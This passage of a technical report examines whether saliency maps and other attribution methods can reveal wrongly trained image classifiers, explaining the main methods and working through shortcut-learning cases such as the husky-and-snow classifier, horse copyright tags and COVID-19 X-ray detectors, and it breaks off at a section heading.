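# Can saliency maps and other explanations detect a wrongly trained model?

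## Saliency maps and the assumption that a bad model will show itself

A saliency map shows how important each part of an input was to a machine-learning model's output. If a neural network labels a photograph "dog", the map is usually a second image of the same shape, in which the pixels that mattered most are the brightest. Researchers also call it an attribution map or a heat map, and they call the procedure that computes it an attribution method. The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017. Their inventors wanted to understand networks that have too many weights for anyone to find the reason for an output by reading them.

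Developers use saliency maps, among other things, to check a model before they release it. They assume that the maps will highlight the dogs in an image if the network has learned to recognise dogs, and other parts of the image if it has learned something else. How far this assumption holds depends on how training goes wrong and what the maps compute.

### How a classifier can score well and still be wrong

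A digital photograph is a long list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image classifier passes that list through a stack of layers and puts out one score for each class. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training is the search for good weights. The developer supplies images $X_{\text{train}}$ with labels $Y_{\text{train}}$, and an algorithm looks for the weights $\theta$ that make a penalty $L$, the loss, as small as possible:

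$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$$

The loss increases as the network's scores get further from the labels. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The developer then measures accuracy on images held back from training.

That formula doesn't refer to dogs, so the model can learn any regularity that lowers the loss. This is why a model can be wrongly trained, meaning that it learned the wrong thing because of faulty data, labels, weights or training, whatever its test score. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts these faults by the stage at which they arise.

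Some faults come from the training images. If every bird in the training set appears against a blue sky, the network can learn to identify birds by the blue background. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this pattern its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Networks are prone to shortcuts because they tend to learn whatever is easiest, and according to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), the background or texture is often easier to learn than the object. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, trace many familiar network failures to shortcuts, from poor generalisation to bias towards majority groups. The test score doesn't reveal the shortcut, and may even be higher because of it, since the held-out images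 usually come from the same collection and have the same blue skies.

Other faults come from the labels. If annotators label a batch of dogs as "bird", the network learns the error. Deep networks can fit even randomly shuffled training labels, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If the same annotators made the same mistakes in the test set, repeating them counts as correct.

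The weights themselves can also suffer damage, for instance when a bug in the code re-initialises some of them and so overwrites what training put there with random numbers. Severe damage ruins accuracy, and anyone who reruns the test will notice. The treacherous version happens after the last test, say while an engineer exports the model, because the score on file then belongs to weights that no longer exist. (An input unlike anything in the training data can also cause errors, but there the training may have been perfectly sound.)

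### What the attribution methods compute

The most intuitive way to find out what a classifier relies on is to cover part of the image with a black box and see whether the prediction changes. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 tutorial, starts with this technique and lists its drawbacks. The model has to run again for every box, and covering one region at a time misses the effect of covering several at once. Most attribution methods are attempts to get a similar answer with less computation or to get a more complete one. In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is one of its numbers, and $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$.

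**Gradient.** This is the original saliency map, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The motivation comes from linear models, where the score is $w \cdot x + b$ and the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but it is approximately linear close to any one image, and the gradient gives the weights of that approximation. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient's largest absolute value over the three colour channels at each pixel. This discards the sign, so a bright pixel may count for or against the class.

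The gradient can be zero even for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives the input no importance, although the input is the only reason the output is 1.

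**Gradient times input.** Here one multiplies each number in the image by its gradient:

$$E_{\text{g}\odot\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The product estimates how much the score would fall if that number were zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, described it as a first-order approximation and found that it gave visibly better maps than the gradient alone. On the flat stretch of the example, the product is still zero.

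**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues' own remedy needs a baseline $\bar{x}$, an image that stands for "nothing there", typically all black:

$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \times \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method adds up the gradients along a straight path from the blank image to the real one. In the one-input example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always sum to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline, a property called completeness.

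**Guided backpropagation.** A computer obtains the gradient by sending a signal backwards through the layers. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed what happens to that signal at each ReLU. With $f^{l}$ for the activation at layer $l$ and $R^{l+1}$ for the signal arriving from the layer above, the rule is:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}_{f^{l} > 0}\; \mathbf{1}_{R^{l+1} > 0}\; R^{l+1}$$

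Guided backpropagation passes the signal through a unit only if the unit was active and the signal is positive, so it discards evidence against the class on the way back to the input. Ordinary backpropagation requires only that the unit was active. Guided backpropagation produces sharp, easily recognisable images, but, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, it does not compute a true gradient.

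In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) stop at the last convolutional layer instead of going all the way back to the pixels. This layer's feature maps $A^k$ are small grids that record where in the image the network detected certain patterns. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that the last convolutional layers offer the best compromise between meaningful content and spatial detail.

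$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. Each feature map is weighted by how much it raises the class score, and the weighted sum shows where the patterns that raise the score lie. The final ReLU discards negative influence, which probably belongs to other classes. The map is coarse. In the VGG and AlexNet networks of the time, the grid measured 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches it over the photograph as a soft blob.

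Experiments often use two variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation work on other principles. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output for each altered copy. Then it fits a simple linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reports the few patches with the largest coefficients. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average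 change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. SHAP approximates this average because there are far too many orders to compute. Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), starts from the output score and distributes it backward layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same down to the pixels. However, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input for networks built from ReLUs, when the bias terms are included in the calculation.

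These methods can disagree even when all of them work as designed. For the toy model $3x_1 + x_2$ with input (1, 5), the gradient ranks $x_1$ first (3 against 1), but gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first (5 against 3). For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, trace the underlying difficulty to having only one prediction from which to determine a score for every input feature, so infinitely many maps fit. A feature's "importance" therefore has no single correct value until somebody adds further requirements.

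### Plausible is not the same as faithful

A map is plausible when it highlights what a human expects, and faithful when it shows what the model relies on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction for explanations of language models and stresses that either property can occur without the other. It suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about a prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

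Anyone can judge a saliency map's plausibility by comparing it with the photograph. Faithfulness is harder to judge because it depends on the network's internal reasons, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

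When evaluating a method, it is easy to confuse a map's faithfulness to the network with its agreement with human expectations. A common score measures how much of a map falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this score but distrusted it because context is sometimes legitimately relevant; their own map of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf. A worse problem for anyone looking for flawed models is that if a network relies on the background, a faithful map will fall outside the box and score poorly. Lundberg and Lee count closer agreement with human intuition among the merits of their methods. Such agreement is reasonable to want when explaining a sound model, but it does not help people recognise an unsound one.

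### Two inferences, one harder than the other

The belief that a bad model will show itself contains two inferences: that an odd saliency map indicates a bad model, and that a sensible map indicates a good one. This report calls the second inference "confirmation by saliency map".

Both inferences, from an odd map to a bad model and from a natural-looking map to a good one, go back to the founding papers. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object. Bach and colleagues offered heat maps to experts so that they could verify a classification intuitively. Ribeiro and colleagues supported the first inference with the example of a patient number that happens to reveal the diagnosis. The leak would be hard to spot from accuracy figures or raw data, but an explanation would list the number among its reasons. They also built a classifier that told wolves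 from huskies by the snow, and LIME highlighted the snow. In the same paper, they made the second inference about an image network whose highlighted regions looked natural to humans, writing that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier".

An odd map shows that a model is bad only if the map is faithful in the region that looks odd and the developer is right about where a good model would look. Either condition can fail. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, and the leaf under the butterfly may be fair evidence for a good model to use. Still, a single odd map gives the developer something to check. She can paint out the snow, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes from wolf to husky. Little is lost if the suspicion was wrong, because the test takes only an afternoon.

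A sensible map supports the model only if a flaw would have made the map look different. That must hold for every kind of flaw, including those with no particular location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can express that reason, because the tone covers the whole image. A network trained on dogs mislabelled as birds may well rely on the dog, so a map that highlights the dog would be both plausible and faithful even though the answer is wrong. The conclusion must also hold for images that nobody inspected. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that one explained prediction is not enough to judge a whole model, and designed a procedure for choosing a varied set of examples. However, choosing better examples doesn't help with a flaw that leaves no trace on any map. Given these limits and the risk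 of confirmation bias in the reader, a sensible map is weak evidence unless somebody has shown how such maps look when the model is bad.

### How much a plausible map should count: an invented example

Bayes' theorem makes the point exact. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 models, of which 20% are flawed, and can use either of two attribution methods. Sound models give plausible maps 90% of the time with either method. Flawed models do so 80% of the time with the first method but only 10% of the time with the second.

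| | Flawed models look plausible 80% of the time | Flawed models look plausible 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models with a plausible map | 720 | 720 |
| Flawed models with a plausible map | 160 | 20 |
| Chance of a flaw after a plausible map | 160 / 880 ≈ 18% | 20 / 740 ≈ 2.7% |
| Chance of a flaw after an odd map | 40 / 120 ≈ 33% | 180 / 260 ≈ 69% |

In the left-hand column the developer started with a 20% chance of a flaw, looked at a reassuring map, and ended at about 18%. She has learned next to nothing. In the right-hand column the same reassuring map brings the chance down to about 2.7%, which might justify a release. The sound models behave identically in both columns. What differs is how often a flawed model produces a plausible map, as the theorem shows in its odds form:

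$$\frac{P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{plausible})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{plausible})} = \frac{P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{flawed})}{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{sound})}$$

Good-looking maps from good models can't be used to estimate the numerator of the last fraction. To measure it, an experimenter needs models that she knows are flawed, ideally because she introduced the flaws herself. She also needs to measure it separately for each kind of flaw, since a method that reveals a model's reliance on a blue sky might miss a wrong label entirely.

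Looking at ten maps of a model instead of one may add little evidence, because they all come from the same weights and the same attribution method. If the 80% and 90% applied to each map independently, ten plausible maps in a row would lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 7%. But if the method draws the outline of the dog whatever the network has learned, the tenth map adds nothing to the first.

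## Case reports in which a map exposed a flawed model

Saliency maps have exposed flawed models on several occasions, and their advocates base a strong argument on these cases. They point out that test scores rarely reveal a shortcut. A developer could search the images for shortcuts, but few people look through thousands of pictures, and those who do tend to look at the objects rather than the corners. She could also alter the inputs and watch the output, but there are far too many alterations to try without a hint. A map provides that hint without requiring a hypothesis in advance, and anyone who knows the subject can immediately recognise an absurd reason for a prediction.

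Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compare models that rely on shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. They add in the supplement that flaws in one popular image collection went unnoticed for almost a decade, and would probably still be unnoticed without methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation.

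Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of internet discussions. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The researchers removed many such words by hand and trained a second classifier, which scored only 88.6%. On web pages about the two subjects from other sources, however, the first classifier scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so choosing by test score would have meant choosing the worse one. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning mostly chose the better one after seeing explanations for a few documents. Other workers deleted words that seemed irrelevant. Three rounds of this took about eleven minutes per classifier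 and made the classifiers much more accurate on the outside pages.

This is a good case because the outside pages confirm the flaw independently of LIME. But the crowd workers had an easier task than most developers do, because they compared two classifiers, one of which had already been cleaned. A developer with a single model has to decide whether its explanations are bad enough to reject it.

### A flaw planted on purpose

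The husky and wolf classifier is probably the best-known example of a map exposing a shortcut, although Ribeiro and colleagues planted the shortcut deliberately to find out whether people would notice. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the output of an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. These 60 predictions show the flaw without relying on LIME.

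The subjects were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

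| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large change, even for a small group. Still, 12 students had already thought of the snow, probably because the two mistakes suggested it. At least one student must have named the snow and trusted the classifier anyway, since 25 named it and only 24 withheld their trust. The experiment had no control group, so part of the improvement may come from looking at the same ten photographs twice. It measures how often trained readers catch one crude flaw when the map shows it clearly, but not how often they would reject a good model, because it didn't include one.

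### A flaw that nobody had suspected

The horse classifier is better evidence that a map can reveal an unsuspected flaw. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small image patches in one long list of numbers and passes it to a linear classifier. The researchers wanted to know how much each classifier relied on context, such as the water around a boat, so they expected to find some relevance outside the objects but had no particular suspicion about horses.

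The Fisher vector classifier and the neural network performed almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60%, though they differed by about 25 points on sheep. Layer-wise relevance propagation produced very different maps for the two. The network's map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector map put almost all its weight on the bottom-left corner, where the photograph had a small copyright tag. The average Fisher vector map over many horse pictures was bright in the same corner. About a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test sets had such a tag, because they came from the same online picture collection.

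When Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These edits, rather than the map, are the main evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, because Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that maps highlight watermarks whether or not the model has learned to use them. The map still led to the discovery, since many people had used the benchmark for years and, as far as anyone knows, none of them had thought of erasing the tag.

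### A flaw suspected from the start

In 2020 several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) had reason to doubt these networks before making any maps, because the training sets combined COVID-19 images from one source with negative images from another. Every systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this kind of training set with 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital and 408 positive ones from scientific publications and websites. They assembled a second set from the Valencia region of Spain, where the positive and negative images had more in common.

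Networks trained on either set had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same set. AUC measures how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On images from the other set, it fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, losing roughly half of its margin above chance. DeGrave and colleagues considered some innocent explanations, but performance also dropped for simpler models, and for the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

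The researchers used maps only after this, to find out what the shortcuts were. They chose expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. The maps frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Sometimes they highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. One map highlighted both the lungs and the side marker.

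To check the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to roughly even. They also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and almost none of those swaps had as large an effect. The maps had also pointed to the shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, the predicted odds rose by a factor of about 700, again far more than with random patches. A different technique pointed to similar features. The researchers trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and it altered the markers and the image borders as well as the lungs.

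Testing at other hospitals thus revealed the problem, and the maps helped to locate the cause. DeGrave and colleagues argue that outside tests can't replace explanations, because some shortcuts work at other hospitals too. Both of their datasets, for example, contained the difference in patient positioning, so a model that exploits it would keep part of its score at the new hospital for a medically irrelevant reason. They conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explanations. This is a fair argument for using maps in addition to outside tests, but not in place of them, particularly since some of the maps from these flawed networks highlighted the lungs.

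The same X-ray collection revealed a flaw in a model trained without diagnostic labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied PubMedCLIP, a network that turns medical images into lists of numbers that other classifiers can use. A flaw in such a network is more serious than a flaw in one classifier, because everything built on it may inherit the flaw. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's output, and its balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, was 88.6%. The classifier was right about every image from the American hospital, but on the mixed collection of web images it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it.

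They then used a variant of relevance propagation that explains why a network treats two images as similar. It divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. PubMedCLIP matched pairs of COVID-19 X-rays by the text printed on them. This fits the false alarms, since text appeared on both positive and negative web images. However, text was an obvious possible cause by 2024, because DeGrave and colleagues had reported four years earlier that annotations in the same collection were a shortcut.

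Kauffmann and colleagues also examined general-purpose networks. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, rated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers put a logo on every test image, so that it no longer distinguished the classes, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. As the researchers acknowledge, earlier work had already found that ordinary classifiers rely on logos to identify garbage trucks. On fish photographs, two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in the picture rather than the fish. Classifiers built on them lost 3.6 and 7.5 points on a balanced set in which every photograph contained a person. An ordinary supervised network's accuracy generally changed less across these tests, so it is less likely that the altered test sets were simply harder.

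### Flaws that people missed in the maps

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, and Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to sort them by computer. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks each map to a small grid (20 by 20 cells in this study), and looks for groups of maps that resemble each other. It links map $i$ to map $j$, setting $w_{ij} = 1$, if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, and sets $w_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. From these links it forms the matrix

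$$L = D - W, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j w_{ij}$$

If the maps fall into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues of $L$ are zero. In practice a few links connect the groups, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. The study used a normalised version of $L$, which makes classes of different sizes comparable. A person then looks at a few examples from each group and decides whether the strategy behind them makes sense.

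The method sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and the wooden hurdles of show-jumping events. The researchers had already found the tag by eye in 2015, although people often credit the clustering with discovering it.

The analysis did find a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound in the comparison. This network needed square inputs, so the developers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes this usually produced smooth blue strips at the top and bottom, and a small cluster of aeroplane maps was bright in those strips. To check whether the strips affected the network's output, the researchers padded the images in other ways. Random noise in the strips lowered the aeroplane score most, and a uniform sky blue lowered it far less. On pictures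 without aeroplanes, strips in a suitable uniform colour raised the aeroplane score. The network didn't depend mainly on the strips, but they could well have caused it to detect aeroplanes in pictures of empty sky.

The researchers, who had developed the attribution method and were looking for this kind of problem, had inspected this network's maps for all 20 classes and missed the strips. *Analyzing Classifiers* had listed aeroplanes among the classes for which the network used the least context, and concluded that such networks decide by the object itself. Clustering helped because the strips are always in the same place. The method compares maps cell by cell, so a cue that moves from picture to picture, like a logo on the side of a truck, would be harder to find.

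An ordinary map may also be unable to show the flaw. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares a photograph with pictures of flawless products and raises an alarm if the pixels differ too much. Its maps mostly highlighted the actual defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. The researchers suspected the background relevance, so they split the maps by spatial frequency, separating broad shapes from fine grain. They found that it came mostly from fine grain that had nothing to do with defects. Then they changed the software that shrinks the photographs to one that smooths away this grain. The images became better, if anything, but the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, which the plain maps gave little reason to expect.

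### The searches that nobody reports

All these cases are limited to those in which somebody found a flaw. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* observes that researchers have often identified Clever Hans effects only in retrospect, and gives an example from drug discovery. Neural networks predicted fairly accurately how strongly a molecule would bind to a protein, and the developers concluded that the networks had learned how the two interact. Later control calculations and explanations showed that the networks had largely memorised the molecules.

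We can't estimate from published cases how often maps reveal a flaw, because failures are rarely published. A developer who looks at a hundred maps of a flawed model and notices nothing doesn't know there is anything to report. If she sees an odd map but the prediction stays the same when she paints out the suspicious corner, she has little to write a paper about. The same 50 published successes could come from 100 flawed models if maps reveal half of all flaws, or from 1,000 if maps reveal one in twenty, in which case developers missed the flaws in 950 models.

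Researchers could narrow this gap by reporting how many models and maps they inspected, and which suspicions turned out to be wrong. A miss like the aeroplane strips is now reported only by luck. That one was reported because the same group returned to the same network four years later with a better tool.

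## Case reports in which a plausible map was taken as proof of a sound model

Many groups that built COVID-19 detectors included a few Grad-CAM images in their papers. The lungs were bright in these images, and the developers took this as confirmation that their networks relied on the right evidence. This conclusion was risky because DeGrave and colleagues had found networks in this field that scored very well with the help of side markers and other shortcuts.

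### Three papers that argue from bright lungs

In *On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection* (2021), Okolo, Katsigiannis and colleagues compared eleven standard networks on 2,905 X-rays of healthy people, COVID-19 patients and patients with other viral pneumonia. The best network was right 98.04% of the time. They made Grad-CAM maps of four COVID-19 images, saw that the highlights lay over the lungs, and wrote that "we can be confident" that the network doesn't rely on artefacts or on the source of the images.

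Okolo and colleagues' database combined images from several collections, and they warned in their introduction that a network trained on such a mixture may learn to recognise the collection instead of the disease. They therefore also tested the network on 243 X-rays from a hospital in Hannover, and it classified 234 as COVID-19. However, all 243 came from COVID-19 patients, so a network that labelled every unfamiliar X-ray "COVID-19" would have scored 100%.

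Ullah, Usman and colleagues (2023), in *Densely attention mechanism based network for COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays*, used COVIDx, a popular collection merged from five public sources. Their version had 17,342 X-rays, and their network reached 97.22% accuracy. They showed Grad-CAM images and an attention map obtained from the network itself. They said one can verify from the attention map that "our model is not making decisions based on inappropriate parts of CXRs" (chest X-rays).

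The same paper contains much better evidence for the model than the map. In three separate tests, Ullah and colleagues trained the network on four of the five sources and tested it on the remaining one, a different source each time. Accuracy ranged from 90.90% to 94.59%. One test set contained only 55 COVID-19 images and no negatives. Another was a collection of COVID-19 images by Cohen and colleagues. Some of those images may have stayed in the training data, because the database that Okolo and colleagues used, another of the five sources, draws on the same collection. The third test was small, with 58 positive and 127 negative images, but it had neither problem, and the network classified 94.59% of the images correctly.

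Mousavi Mojab, Shams and colleagues (2021), in *EpistoNet*, avoided public collections because they couldn't verify the quality, and instead used 2,500 X-rays from one hospital group in Detroit, half of them from COVID-19 patients. Their system correctly classified 95% of the positive and 93% of the negative test images. After looking at Grad-CAM maps of correct predictions, they found it "obvious that our model is focusing on lung opacities", the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes. They attributed the wrong predictions to similar textures or to the medical devices and wires in the pictures. But if wires can cause wrong predictions, they may also contribute to some correct ones, for instance because sicker patients have more of them, and the paper doesn't test this.

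None of this shows that any of the three models is flawed, but researchers can check whether their training data contained shortcuts. No such check seems to have been published for the Detroit images. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports possible signs of shortcuts in COVIDx. Three networks had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx's own test images, but performed much worse on X-rays from elsewhere and could not tell the classes apart on realistic hospital data from Leeds. Their Grad-CAM maps commonly highlighted bones and soft tissue, even for a correct COVID-19 prediction made with a probability of 0.938. Maps for COVIDx images thus looked odd in one paper and reassuring in another. However, performance can fall at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts, so a more direct test is needed to show that the data contain them.

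### Hiding the lungs

The direct test is to hide the lungs and measure how well a network still performs. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* explains that the AUC should then drop to about 0.5 (chance), because COVID-19 pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. If the AUC stays high, something outside the lungs predicts the label.

One way to check whether a network relies on cues outside the lungs is to train a new network on images with the lungs removed. If the new network succeeds, the data contain a usable cue outside the lungs, but the original network may have ignored it. Another way is to show the altered images to the original network. This tests the network that the developer wants to release, but low accuracy is hard to interpret, since a network that has never seen an X-ray with a hole in it may fail for that reason alone. High accuracy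 is much more informative, because it shows that the network can classify the images without seeing the lungs.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, put a black square over the middle of X-rays from four public collections, hiding most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an older standard network, to identify which collection each image came from. With the largest square, it distinguished the Cohen collection from ChestX-ray8, a large American collection, with an AUC of 0.928, and the other pairs with AUCs between 0.987 and 0.999. Okolo and colleagues' database draws on both the Cohen collection and ChestX-ray8. ChestX-ray8 is older than the pandemic, so all its images are negative for COVID-19, and a network that recognises the collection can label them correctly from that alone.

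In a second experiment, again with the lungs hidden, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate the COVID-19 collection from two of the others, then tested it with the collection they had left out. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68, and the network labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. It had apparently learned to recognise the two negative collections and classified everything else as positive. Such a network would score very well on 243 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from Hannover. There is no evidence that Okolo and colleagues' network works this way, but neither their outside test nor their maps can rule it out.

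Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, examined COVIDx, an image collection. By then, more than 500 research works had used its images or the workflow published with it. They used software to find the lungs in each image and made several altered versions of the collection. In one version, they removed the lungs along their outline. Because the outline of the hole might still contain useful information, they removed the whole boxes around the lungs in another. They trained five networks separately on each version. With three classes, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

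| Accuracy of each network on COVIDx | Whole image | Lungs only | Lungs cut out | Boxes around lungs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDNet-CXR3-A | 91.0% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 84.7% |
| COVIDNet-CXR4-A | 91.3% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| AlexNet | 91.7% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 81.7% |
| VGG-11 | 93.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 91.7% | 92.7% | 89.7% |

Removing the lungs from the images lowered performance by at most 4.4 percentage points, and three of the five networks performed better without the lungs than with only the lungs. Even the boxes lowered performance by no more than 10 points.

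Sadre and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps of the ResNet-50 networks. The maps typically highlighted the lungs when they were visible, and regions such as the stomach and arms when they weren't. Sadre and colleagues suggest that the highlights may be arbitrary. This goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows, because each version of the images had its own network, and the one that saw the lungs may have used them. But a network can evidently score almost as well on COVIDx without seeing any lungs, so a high score doesn't show that it has learned to recognise the disease, and a map that highlights the lungs adds little evidence that it has.

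A shortcut can also lie inside the lungs. In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, researchers hid everything except the lungs before training and testing four networks. This did not change performance on the COVIDx dataset, and performance remained much lower on X-rays from Valencia. One of the networks, ResNet50, found 87% of the COVID-19 cases in COVIDx and 64% of those in Valencia, and the share of its positive results that were correct fell from 97% to 63%. The paper attributes the bias to differences in contrast and noise between the sources, which affect the whole image. A network that relies on the contrast of the lung area could produce a faithful map that highlights only the lungs and doesn't reveal the problem. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* recommends a popular remedy, cropping X-rays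 to the lungs so that the model has to use the relevant area, but although cropping removes the side markers, it leaves the contrast unchanged.

### Five versions of the same X-rays

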